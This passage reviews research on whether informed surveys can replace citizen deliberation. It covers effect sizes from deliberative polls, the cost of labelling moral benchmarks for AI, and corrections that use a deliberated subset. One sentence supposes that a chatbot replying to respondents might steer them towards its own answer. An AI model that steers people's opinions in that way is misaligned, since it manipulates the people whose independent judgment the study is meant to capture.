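O'Malley and colleagues also measured how far each person's answers moved in either direction. The deliberators moved further on seven of the eight questions about the deficit, but clearly further on only two. So people in the information group did change their answers, but their changes largely cancelled out. Some of that movement was probably ordinary switching. The two clear differences were on selling state assets and bringing back student fees. The two expert speakers at the weekend agreed with each other on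 both, so the deliberators may have been following the experts as much as one another.

The Irish groups were not randomly assigned. The information group consisted of people who had shown interest in the weekend but couldn't come, and they were less interested in politics than those who attended. They had agreed to receive the papers, but nobody tested whether they had read them.

*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Tanzania that avoided unequal groups by using random assignment. It studied opinions on how to use the country's newly discovered natural gas. According to IGC, a research centre that helped fund the work, 400 people from a national sample of 2,000 spent two days watching educational videos, talking in small groups and questioning experts. Deliberation increased support for independent oversight of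 gas revenues, for limits on government borrowing, and for selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home.

Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017) report in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* that information alone had no significant effect. This doesn't prove that the effect was zero, but it agrees with the Irish result and comes from a study with a stronger design. Sandefur and colleagues found no evidence that facilitators or other group members had pushed people's opinions in a particular direction, so simple conformity probably doesn't explain what deliberation added.

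### Change before the discussion begins

Other studies seem to show the opposite. In 2003 Goodin and Niemeyer reported on a citizens' jury, a small panel that hears evidence on an issue and then discusses it. They questioned its 12 members after the evidence and found that most of the change in attitudes had happened before the discussion began. In a Danish deliberative poll on joining the euro, Andersen and Hansen found that opinions changed more between the first interview and a survey taken after people received the briefing than during the weekend of deliberation. Neither study had a control group, and the Danish interviews used different methods at different stages, which could have affected the answers.

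*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) gives more detailed figures from a European deliberative poll held in 2009. It compares the average opinions of the 348 participants when they were recruited, when they arrived and when they left, all on scales from 0 to 10.

| | Recruitment | Arrival | End | Share of the shift present on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
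| Favourable to immigration | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 53% |
| Immigration is a serious problem | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 63% |
| Put the climate before growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 54% |
| Climate change is a serious problem | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 53% |

If the briefing caused all the change before arrival, its recovery ratio would be between 0.5 and 0.6. That is probably too high, because a European election campaign was under way and the participants had already answered the questions once, either of which could have changed their answers. Sanders's control group answered only at recruitment and in August, two months after the elections. By then its members had moved 0.24 points towards putting the climate first without attending any event, more than half of the 0.42 points that participants had moved before they arrived.

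These participants also knew they would spend three days discussing the issues with strangers. That gave them a good reason to read the briefing and talk about it at home, while someone who receives slides or papers in the post has almost none. This difference could explain much of the conflict between the studies. In the trials with a separate information group, nobody in that group expected a discussion, and the information had little effect. In the studies that followed the deliberators themselves, participants were preparing for an event, and a lot changed before it began. If expecting to discuss an issue makes people think harder about it, a survey might get some of that benefit by telling respondents to expect an audience.

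The New Haven experiment shows that preparing for an event doesn't always change people's minds. Participants received briefing materials on both local issues before the weekend. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, those who had not yet discussed revenue sharing had not changed their opinion of it at all, while those who had discussed it had changed theirs dramatically. The session included questions to experts as well as small-group discussion, so either could have caused the change.

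The airport discussion had only a slight effect, probably because the main local newspaper had published 74 articles about the airport in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. Farrar and colleagues cite a similar pattern across seven deliberative polls, where opinions changed less when participants knew more at the start (a correlation of −0.61). Seven polls are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If the pattern holds for moral judgments, deliberation is most needed for unfamiliar cases.

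### Making people work through the material alone

Minozzi and colleagues tested a stronger form of informed survey than mailed papers. In 2017 they recruited residents of Idaho and North Carolina to consider immigration reform, and told them that a senator from their state would receive a report on the results. The analysis covers 402 people in three randomly assigned groups:

- 198 people discussed the issue by text chat in moderated groups of two to nine. They watched short videos, considered arguments for and against three approaches to reform, and said which policies they favoured and which drawbacks they could accept. This took 45 to 60 minutes.
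- 102 people went through the same steps in a survey, without the chat. The survey made them wait before they could move on to the next screen.
- 102 people in a control group had access to the same information and videos but could skip them. Like the survey without chat, this took 10 to 20 minutes.

Everyone then answered 41 questions, which the researchers grouped into nine outcomes and scored from 0 to 100. On average, the discussion raised scores by 5.8 points over the control group, and the survey that imitated it raised them by 3.3, a statistically significant difference between the two.

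| | Discussion | Imitation survey |
|---|---|---|
| All nine outcomes | +5.8 | +3.3 |
| Satisfaction with the session | +10 | +4 |
| Feeling that one's mind had changed | +9 | +5 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | +9 | +3 |
| Correct answers to factual questions | +4 | +7 |

The outcomes were mostly satisfaction, emotions, trust in government and people's own sense of having changed. None measured people's final opinions on immigration, so dividing 3.3 by 5.8 doesn't show that the survey recovered 57% of the benefits of discussion. Minozzi and colleagues also questioned people only after the session, so they couldn't measure how much anyone had changed, and people who enjoyed a discussion may overestimate how much it changed their minds.

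The survey may have improved knowledge more than the discussion did, though the three-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the test had only six questions. The result is still encouraging for the part of a considered judgment that depends on facts. The control group could have looked at the same material, so the seven-point gain shows the value of making people go through a briefing instead of just offering it.

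The groups may also have differed in ways that affected the results. People in the discussion group had to turn up at a fixed time. Some didn't, and 32 of those who did never completed the survey. The researchers used statistical weights to make the groups comparable on characteristics such as age, education and interest in politics, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. More than 80% of the sample had a college degree, so the imitation survey might work less well for the general public.

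A German experiment by Maier and Bächtiger (2024) measured opinions on whether non-citizens should be allowed to vote. One group read information, another read it and also responded to a set of arguments, and a control group did neither. Tabero, Maier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change* that responding to the arguments led people to give a wider range of reasons and weigh them in more complex ways, but didn't change their opinions. Tetlock found a similar pattern among people who expected to face an unknown audience.

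This result may mean that reflection falls short of deliberation, which would have changed people's opinions. Or people may already have held the opinions they would have after deliberating, and reflection only helped them explain why. The German study can't show which is true because nobody in it took part in a group discussion. Tabero and colleagues designed a British follow-up that adds live text discussion, as well as groups that reflect or discuss without receiving information.

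### How much people switch without deliberating

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measured how much people changed their answers with and without deliberation in two online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll covered bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, with 6,342 deliberators and 6,101 controls in 32 countries. The 2023 poll covered rules for generative AI, with 1,529 deliberators and 1,094 controls in four countries. In each poll, the controls answered the initial and final surveys but received no briefing.

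The researchers wanted to know whether deliberation changes who agrees more strongly than whom. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every possible pair of people before and after:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10. At first Dev gives it 2, Eva 4, Finn 7 and Gita 9. Later Dev gives it 5, Eva 3, Finn 6 and Gita 8. Five of the six possible pairs keep their order and one, Dev and Eva, reverses, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It would be 1 if every pair kept its order and about 0 if the second ranking were unrelated to the first.

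| | τ, controls | τ, deliberators | Pairs that changed order, controls | Pairs that changed order, deliberators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.296 | 0.248 | 35% | 38% |
| 2023 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 31% | 34% |

The values of τ are medians across 71 questions in 2022 and 44 in 2023, and the percentages are calculated from them. Deliberation reordered people more than a plain retest did on nearly every question. But it added only about three percentage points to the share of pairs that changed order, and people who merely answered twice showed more than 90% as much reordering as deliberators. Some of this reordering comes from ties. When two people give the same rating in one survey but not in the other, the researchers have to order them arbitrarily, so the pair may count as having changed places.

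Deliberation could still achieve a lot, because τ doesn't measure shifts that everyone shares. If all four people had raised their rating by one point, average support would have gone up and τ would still be 1. τ also can't distinguish random misreporting from a change of mind. The controls' switches may be mostly misreporting, as in a simple noise model of a retest, while the deliberators had new reasons to reconsider.

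The spread of opinion also narrowed among the controls, who did not deliberate, on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 43 of the 44 in 2023. If people in an informed survey disagree slightly less on a question after a briefing than before it, the briefing may therefore have had nothing to do with the change. Among the deliberators, opinions became more spread out on 28 questions in 2022 and on four in 2023.

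The main limitation for someone designing a substitute is that the control groups were not given the briefing, so the difference between them and the deliberators could come from the briefing, the experts or the discussion. If a third group had received only the briefing, these polls would have been the best available test of an informed survey, with well over a hundred questions on which to compare the shifts.

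### What participants take from one another

Transcripts give some idea of what people gain from discussion that they might not get from a briefing. Goyal and colleagues analysed 6,232 statements from 116 small groups at a 2021 event on political, climate and economic reform at American colleges. A language model rated each statement's support for the proposal from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support). When a group's average support was one point higher, its opinion moved 1.60 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. This link was stronger in groups that backed their views with examples, but not in groups that raised more new ideas.

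People who said nothing about a proposal also tended to move with their group, by 1.19 points. If listening is enough, a survey could let respondents read or watch good arguments from a real discussion. But we can't tell from the transcripts what caused the change. If the briefing had impressed everyone in a group, they would have spoken in favour of the proposal and become more favourable to it even if the discussion had no effect.

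Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, found signs that taking part in discussion also matters. He studied 264 people who discussed American politics by voice chat in 2004, and counted the well-argued remarks that other members addressed directly to each participant. On four issues, each such remark from someone more liberal was associated with a liberal shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Remarks from more conservative members were associated with smaller conservative shifts on three of the issues. People who learned more facts did not change their opinions more.

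The personal replies were not randomly assigned, and people who were open to changing their minds may have attracted more of them, so the replies may not have caused these shifts. If they did, a printed briefing cannot reproduce the full effect of deliberation, because it cannot reply to individual readers. A chatbot could reply, but it might steer people towards its own answer.

The finding on knowledge also conflicts with Fishkin and Luskin's evidence that the best-informed participants account for a disproportionate share of the change. Westwood suggests that other polls often dealt with obscure subjects, on which people form an opinion as they learn, while his participants discussed the Iraq war and free trade, which they already knew about.

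### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when the studies are set side by side, because they did not measure the same thing.

| Study | What it compared | Topic | Outcome | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Deliberation, mailed slides, surveys only | Dementia research (ethical) | Willingness to take part, enrol others or be overruled | 0.2 to 0.5 at first, none after a month |
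| Sandefur and colleagues | Deliberation, information, no treatment | Gas revenues | Policy opinions | Near 0, as information had no clear effect |
| O'Malley and colleagues | Deliberation, mailed papers, surveys only (not random) | Taxes and spending | Policy opinions | About 0 |
| Farrar and colleagues | People who had and had not yet discussed an issue | Airport, revenue sharing | Policy opinions | About 0 for revenue sharing |
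| Sanders | The same people at recruitment, arrival and end | Immigration, climate | Policy opinions | 0.5 to 0.6 at most |
| Goodin and Niemeyer | 12 jurors before and after discussion | A policy issue | Policy opinions | No control group |
| Minozzi and colleagues | Discussion, imitation survey, optional information | Immigration | Satisfaction, felt change, knowledge | None, as opinions were not an outcome |
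| Maier and Bächtiger | Reading, reading and responding, neither | Votes for non-citizens | Opinions and reasons | None, as nobody deliberated in a group |
| Goyal and colleagues | Deliberation, repeated survey | Virtual worlds, AI | Order and spread of opinions | None, as nobody had only a briefing |

The highest ratios come from Sanders, whose participants were preparing for an event, and from the first survey after Kim and colleagues posted their slides. The ratios near zero come from groups whose average opinion hardly moved after they received information with no discussion to follow. None of the researchers whose studies gave a usable ratio made sure that the information group had read the material. Minozzi and colleagues made people go through the material but didn't measure their opinions. The published ratios therefore come mostly from tests of handing out information, and a survey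 with enforced reading, ratings of each reason and a request for arguments on both sides might do better. No one has yet compared where opinions end up after such a survey with where they end up after deliberation.

The timing of the survey also matters, since the effect of the dementia slides had disappeared a month later. The early answers are probably better for a benchmark, because respondents don't need to remember the briefing for their answers to serve as labels. But the deliberators' views lasted better, which may mean they had thought about the issue more deeply.

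Only the dementia trial asked a mainly ethical question, though voting rights for non-citizens also have a moral side. It is hard to predict how the results would apply to other moral questions. A case such as Maria's promise to her elderly neighbour involves few unfamiliar facts, so people would learn less from a briefing. Discussion might matter more, because someone in the group may have cared for a parent after a fall or had a confidence betrayed, or it might matter less, because most people have already argued about promises with friends and family.

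The British follow-up to the German experiment offers a good design for testing this. Researchers could divide respondents into six groups, which would judge the same moral cases with or without a briefing and either answer directly, work through the reasons alone or discuss them in a small group. The group that answers directly without a briefing should do so twice, to measure how often people change their answers anyway. Everyone who gets a briefing should get the same one and pass the same reading check, so that differences in the text can't explain a difference between working alone and discussing. Researchers could then calculate a recovery ratio for the whole set of cases, and repeat the questions a month later to see which answers last.

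## Cost per item and the labelling of large benchmarks

A survey design that works on a dozen moral cases may be too expensive for a benchmark of several thousand. Most of the money goes to respondents' time and writing briefings, so the cost depends on the number of items, how many people judge each one, and whether items can share a briefing.

### How recent benchmarks get their labels

Some benchmark builders pay crowd workers. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) paid American and British workers on MTurk $12 an hour to rate how acceptable various actions would be in a pictured situation. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), on what AI agents should keep private, paid 599 Prolific workers £10 an hour. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had native speakers of 14 languages judge answers to questions about public issues such as migration and religion.

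Other benchmarks rely on experts. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 specialists in moral philosophy listed what good reasoning about each dilemma should include or avoid, and another expert reviewed each list. For *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) automatically generated tasks in which an AI agent has to favour one value over another. Psychologists then checked each task, and a language model scored the agents' behaviour.

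Some benchmarks use almost no human labels. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) takes pairs of opposing prompts from Wikipedia's sections on controversies and uses a language model to judge whether a chatbot takes the same position in both answers. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has models judge how well one another's responses fit a written set of values, and compares the results with human judgments.

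| Benchmark | Items | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| *MoReBench* | 1,000 | Experts write the criteria, a model applies them |
| Chang and colleagues | 1,000 | Models, in about 30,000 comparisons |
| Dong and colleagues | 4,335 | Psychologists check the tasks, a model scores |
| Chen and colleagues | 4,750 | Two native speakers, and a third if they disagree |
| Park and colleagues | 21,977 | Three crowd workers |
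| Gupta and colleagues | 114,745 | A model, checked against 200 human annotations |

Older collections vary just as much. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) lists six, with between 1,500 and 218,000 texts.

Chen and colleagues replaced any item on which their two annotators could not resolve a disagreement. That makes sense if every item needs one agreed answer, but it removes the items on which reflection would probably matter most. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats its majority labels more cautiously, as a practical point of comparison rather than the moral truth. Three people from the same pool of five judged each item, so the full set of labels reflects the views of only five people.

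Benchmark builders can also reuse existing surveys. *PLURAL* (2026) starts from the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, because crowdsourcing on a global scale is hard. Reusing a survey saves the cost of new respondents, but the builder has to accept its questions and its raw answers.

### How many people should judge each item

With three judges, the share who approve of an act can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Three ratings are also noisy. Park and colleagues took pairs of actions with clearly different average ratings and checked whether one worker ranked them in the same order as the other two. The orders matched 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

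With 20 judges, the 95% margin of error on an evenly split item is about 22 percentage points, and with 100 judges, about 10. Twenty judges are enough to tell a contested item from a nearly unanimous one, but far too few to detect a five-point shift on a single item.

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more judges or more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons between models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 responses to each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) favoured more items, but compared only one rating per document with two ratings on half as many documents. Two ratings give almost no information about how a population divides, so a benchmark that uses this division as its label needs larger panels of judges.

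Panels may also need to be larger if the same people judge many items, because an unusually strict person who judges a batch of 20 items lowers approval on all of them. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for the same people judging many items, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

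### What each design costs

The respondents' pay is

pay = items × judges per item × (minutes per judgment / 60) × hourly wage.

Labelling 5,000 items with 20 judges each requires 100,000 paid judgments. At $12 an hour, each extra minute per judgment adds $20,000. The times in the table are assumptions, and the costs include only pay.

| Design | Minutes per judgment | Hours of work | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
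| Raw survey, 10 seconds per item | 0.17 | 278 | $3,300 |
| Raw survey, 30 seconds per item | 0.5 | 833 | $10,000 |
| Ten-minute briefing shared by 20 items, then 30 seconds per item | 1 | 1,667 | $20,000 |
| The same, with all the questions repeated in a second session | 1.5 | 2,500 | $30,000 |
| Separate briefing for every item, ten minutes including the answer | 10 | 16,667 | $200,000 |
| One hour of online discussion for every six items | 10 | 16,667 | $200,000 |

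Ten seconds is realistic only for items of a sentence or two. The scenarios in *MoReBench* average 195 words, which take about a minute to read at 200 words a minute, so even a raw survey of 5,000 such items would cost about $19,500. Tasks with arguments take longer. Participants in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) earned $4, or about $12 an hour, for rating arguments about four dilemmas and completing an attention check. That works out to about four minutes and $0.80 for each of the five items, so 100,000 judgments would cost $80,000 at the same rate.

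An hour's discussion of six items costs as much in pay as a survey with a separate briefing for each item, because both take ten minutes per person per item. So an informed survey isn't automatically cheaper than deliberation, and most of the saving comes from sharing briefings across items. But ten minutes is very little time to deliberate about an unfamiliar case, especially if it includes the briefing. In the American trial of online discussion about immigration, groups spent 45 to 60 minutes on a single issue.

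Discussion also needs moderators. If the 20 people who judge each set of six items meet in two groups of ten, 5,000 items require 1,667 sessions. At an assumed $30 an hour, moderators would add $50,000.

Two sessions cost $30,000 only if everyone comes back, and many people in the kidney-allocation studies did not. If 70% return, the researchers have to recruit about 29 people per item to finish with 20. This raises the cost of the first session from $20,000 to $28,600, and the total to $38,600.

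Fees, replacements and briefings complete the budget:

total cost = pay × (1 + f) / (1 − d) + number of briefings × cost of each briefing,

where f is the platform's fee as a share of pay and d is the share of paid answers that researchers have to replace, for example because people dropped out or failed a reading check. Suppose f is 30% and d is 10%. Writers and reviewers earn $40 an hour and together spend three hours on a briefing for one item, or six hours on a briefing for 20.

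| | Raw survey, 10 seconds | Shared briefings | Separate briefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents' pay | $3,300 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Fees and replacements | $1,500 | $8,900 | $88,900 |
| Writing and reviewing | none | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | $4,800 | $88,900 | $888,900 |

On these assumptions, the briefings cost about twice as much as the respondents. Doubling the number of respondents in the shared design would raise the total cost by a third. Adding a rival briefing for every group of items would raise it by two-thirds, even without adding respondents.

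### How long the work takes

At three hours each, 5,000 separate briefings would take 15,000 hours, or about eight people working for a year. The 250 shared briefings would take 1,500 hours. The 53 experts behind *MoReBench* wrote criteria for an average of 19 dilemmas each. To cover 5,000 items, the same team would have to write 94 briefings each and then review another 94 each.

Language models could draft the briefings. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had models write lists of criteria for 100 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas, and the best models captured 89% of the considerations in the human lists. A typical list has 23 entries, so a draft might lack two or three. If using a model's draft reduced the human work on each separate briefing from three hours to one, the cost of writing would fall from $600,000 to $200,000. But the reviewer would have to notice missing considerations,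 which is harder than correcting text that is already there.

Respondents' attention is limited too. In the shared design, one session takes 20 minutes and covers 20 items. With separate briefings, 20 items would take more than three hours, so each person could judge only two or three in a sitting. The shared design needs 5,000 sessions. A pool as large as the one for *PrivacyAlign* could supply them if each member took part eight or nine times, for nearly three hours in total. By then, fatigue might affect their answers, as it may have in the kidney studies.

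A delay between sessions adds little to participants' pay but lengthens the study. Keswani and colleagues allowed up to three days between sessions, so five sessions could take nearly two weeks. The delays for different groups can overlap. If 500 people complete the first session each week, 5,000 first sessions take ten weeks, and a one-week delay before the second session extends the total to eleven.

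Discussion is harder to schedule, because everyone in a group has to be online at the same time. Ten moderators who each run four groups a day would need 42 working days to run 1,667 sessions, plus time for groups that have to be rescheduled when people don't turn up.

### Reflecting only on contested items

A builder can save money by running a raw survey on every item and writing briefings only for the items that divide people. At 30 seconds per judgment, the raw survey costs $10,000. Suppose approval is between 30% and 70% on 1,000 of the 5,000 items. Giving each of those a separate ten-minute briefing costs $40,000 in pay and $120,000 for writing the briefings. Doing the same for all 5,000 items would cost $200,000 and $600,000.

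The saving shrinks as the share of contested items grows, so it would be smaller for MoralChoice, where 680 of the 1,367 scenarios are ambiguous by design (*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, 2026). Evidence of disagreement already exists for some items. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collected 22,451 personal dilemmas from Reddit and scored each one from 0.5, when commenters were evenly divided, to 1, when they all agreed. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests looking in existing data for patterns in who disagrees about which items, and spending a limited budget on specific sets of items.

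Models can also help choose the items. Chen and colleagues had three language models judge their material beforehand. For each language and topic, they aimed for 50 items, including 30 on which the models disagreed. A question that divides people may get no extra attention if the models agree on it.

Park and colleagues required workers to confirm any rating that differed from a model's by at least one point on a five-point scale. This happened on 24% of the scenarios, and workers changed their rating in 6.9% of those cases, or 1.7% of all scenarios. This suggests that a prompt to reconsider is unlikely to change many labels by itself. A briefing could still be useful, because these workers received no new facts or arguments.

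Nearly everyone may agree on an item because nobody knows a crucial fact, so a survey that sends only divided items for reflection would miss some important changes in judgment. The builder can check for this by also briefing people on a random 200 of the other 4,000 items, which adds $8,000 in pay. If approval of those items changes much, the 30% to 70% range is too narrow.

Chance also affects which items count as contested. If 65% of the population would approve of an act, there is about a one in four chance that more than 70% of the 20 judges do, in which case the item gets no briefing. Selecting contested items also biases the measurement of shifts, because items that looked evenly divided partly by chance will tend to look less divided next time. A fresh raw sample of the chosen items makes it possible to separate this drift from the effect of the briefing.

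### Grouping items under one briefing

Park and colleagues save some reading time by asking about several actions in the same picture. A shared briefing extends this idea. If a ten-minute briefing covers five items and each answer takes 30 seconds, pay for the whole benchmark is $50,000. It falls to $20,000 with 20 items per briefing and to $14,000 with 50. Using about 20 items therefore achieves most of the possible saving, and a session with 50 would last 35 minutes.

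Grouping items under one explanation works if they depend on the same facts. Twenty questions about care at the end of life could share an explanation of consent, pain relief and prognosis. The cases of Maria's elderly neighbour and the dying brother's diaries both involve promises, but they could not share an explanation in the same way, because the facts about falls are irrelevant to the diaries. Chen and colleagues' topics, such as gender equality and human rights, would also be too broad for one short text. A benchmark builder may have to choose narrow subjects first and then write items about them, which limits what the benchmark can cover.

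A slanted sentence in a shared briefing can also push 20 labels in the same direction. Someone who has just judged one case may judge the next one differently to stay consistent. Shuffling the items helps with these order effects, but only comparing the results with those from a different briefing would reveal the effect of the text.

### Correcting cheap labels with a deliberated sample

Another option is to collect cheap labels for every item and deliberated labels for a random subset. The difference between them in the subset then corrects the average for the whole benchmark:

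corrected average = average cheap label, all items + average of (deliberated label − cheap label), subset.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces this formula to survey statistics in the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers now call it "prediction-powered inference" and usually use a model's predictions as the cheap labels. Here the cheap labels would be raw survey answers.

Suppose average approval across all 5,000 items is 42% in the raw survey. Researchers pick 200 items at random for people to deliberate about. Average approval on those 200 is 44% in the raw survey and 49% after deliberation. The corrected average for all 5,000 is 42 + (49 − 44) = 47%. Using the deliberated items alone would give 49%, which is too high if those 200 items happened to get more approval than usual.

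The precision depends on how much the difference varies from item to item:

standard error ≈ √(1 − n/N) × s/√n,

where N is the number of items, n is the number in the subset, and s is the standard deviation of the differences. If s is 15 percentage points, the standard error is 1.0 point and the 95% interval is about 45% to 49%. If deliberated approval itself has a standard deviation of 30 points across items, it would take about 700 deliberated items to achieve the same precision without the raw survey. In participants' pay, the 200 items cost $8,000 and the raw survey $10,000, compared with $200,000 for discussing everything.

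The raw answers don't have to be accurate for the correction to work, but the subset has to be random. If researchers choose the items that seem most suitable for discussion, the correction may not apply to the rest. They also have to collect the cheap labels in the same way for all items, and the subset has to be large enough for the interval to be reliable. If each group discusses six items, one persuasive person can affect all six labels. The 200 items then provide less information than 200 separate discussions would, so researchers should calculate the standard error from the results for each set of six.

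Researchers can reduce their reliance on the cheap labels by giving them a weight λ:

corrected average = deliberated average, subset + λ × (cheap average, all items − cheap average, subset).

In the example this is 49 + λ(42 − 44). A weight of 1 gives 47%, as before, and a weight of 0 ignores the raw survey and gives 49%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluating AI, notes that any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate. The choice of weight affects only the estimate's precision.

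*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows how much the best weight can reduce the variance of the estimate. The reduction equals the square of the correlation between the cheap and expensive labels across items, so a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance by 81%, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 25%. Easy items can produce a high correlation almost automatically, so the correlation among contested items is a better guide to whether the raw survey helps where it matters.

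Researchers may also want to deliberate on a larger share of the contested items. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses a similar problem, how to divide a limited human sample between survey questions when models predict the answers. Suppose a moral benchmark has 1,000 contested items and 4,000 others, and deliberation on 100 items from each group raises approval by an average of 9 points for the contested items and 1 point for the others. Weighting each average by its group's share of the benchmark gives the right correction, 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 points. Averaging the 200 differences without weights would give 5 points, because contested items make up half the sample but only a fifth of the benchmark.

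A benchmark that reports a separate average for each topic needs some deliberated items in every topic. Emmenegger and colleagues warn that a correction from other topics gives biased results if the gap between cheap and expensive labels differs between topics. Their method uses other topics to learn how cheap labels usually translate into expensive ones, then corrects any remaining error with labels from the topic itself. It improves on the ordinary weighted correction only if the relationship between cheap and expensive labels is curved. That could well be true of moral judgments, since deliberation may move evenly divided items a long way but can't raise 98% approval by more than two points.

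### When single items are still wrong

A correct average doesn't make the individual labels correct. Suppose researchers add the average shift of five points to every item, including these two:

| | Raw | Raw plus 5 | Deliberated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 40% | 45% | 65% |
| Item B | 60% | 65% | 45% |
| Average | 50% | 55% | 55% |

The corrected average is exactly right, but the majority is on the wrong side for both items, so a model that gave the deliberated answer to each would score zero. Deliberating about more of the other items would make the estimate of the average shift more precise but would not fix either label.

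The same problem affects groups of people. Suppose deliberation raises approval among graduates from 50% to 60% and leaves it at 40% among an equally large group of non-graduates. Adding the average shift of five points to both groups gives 55% and 45%, so the gap appears to be 10 points instead of 20. Mozer shows that a larger labelled sample cannot remove this bias, and researchers have to estimate the correction separately for each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an extreme hypothetical in which a model swaps the answers of two equal groups, so it predicts the total perfectly but is wrong by 60 points about each group.

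The correction is more useful for a model's total score, which is an average over items. Suppose a model agrees with the raw majority on 80% of the 5,000 items. On the 200 deliberated items, it agrees with the raw majority on 79% and with the deliberated majority on 72%. Its corrected score is 80 + (72 − 79) = 73%. If replacing the raw majority with the deliberated one changes whether the model's answer counts as right on 15% of the deliberated items, the 95% interval is about 68% to 78%. Halving the width of that interval would take about 700 deliberated items and raise the participants' pay for discussion from $8,000 to about $29,000. Even then, the correction would not identify which of the model's answers to the other 4,300 items were wrong.
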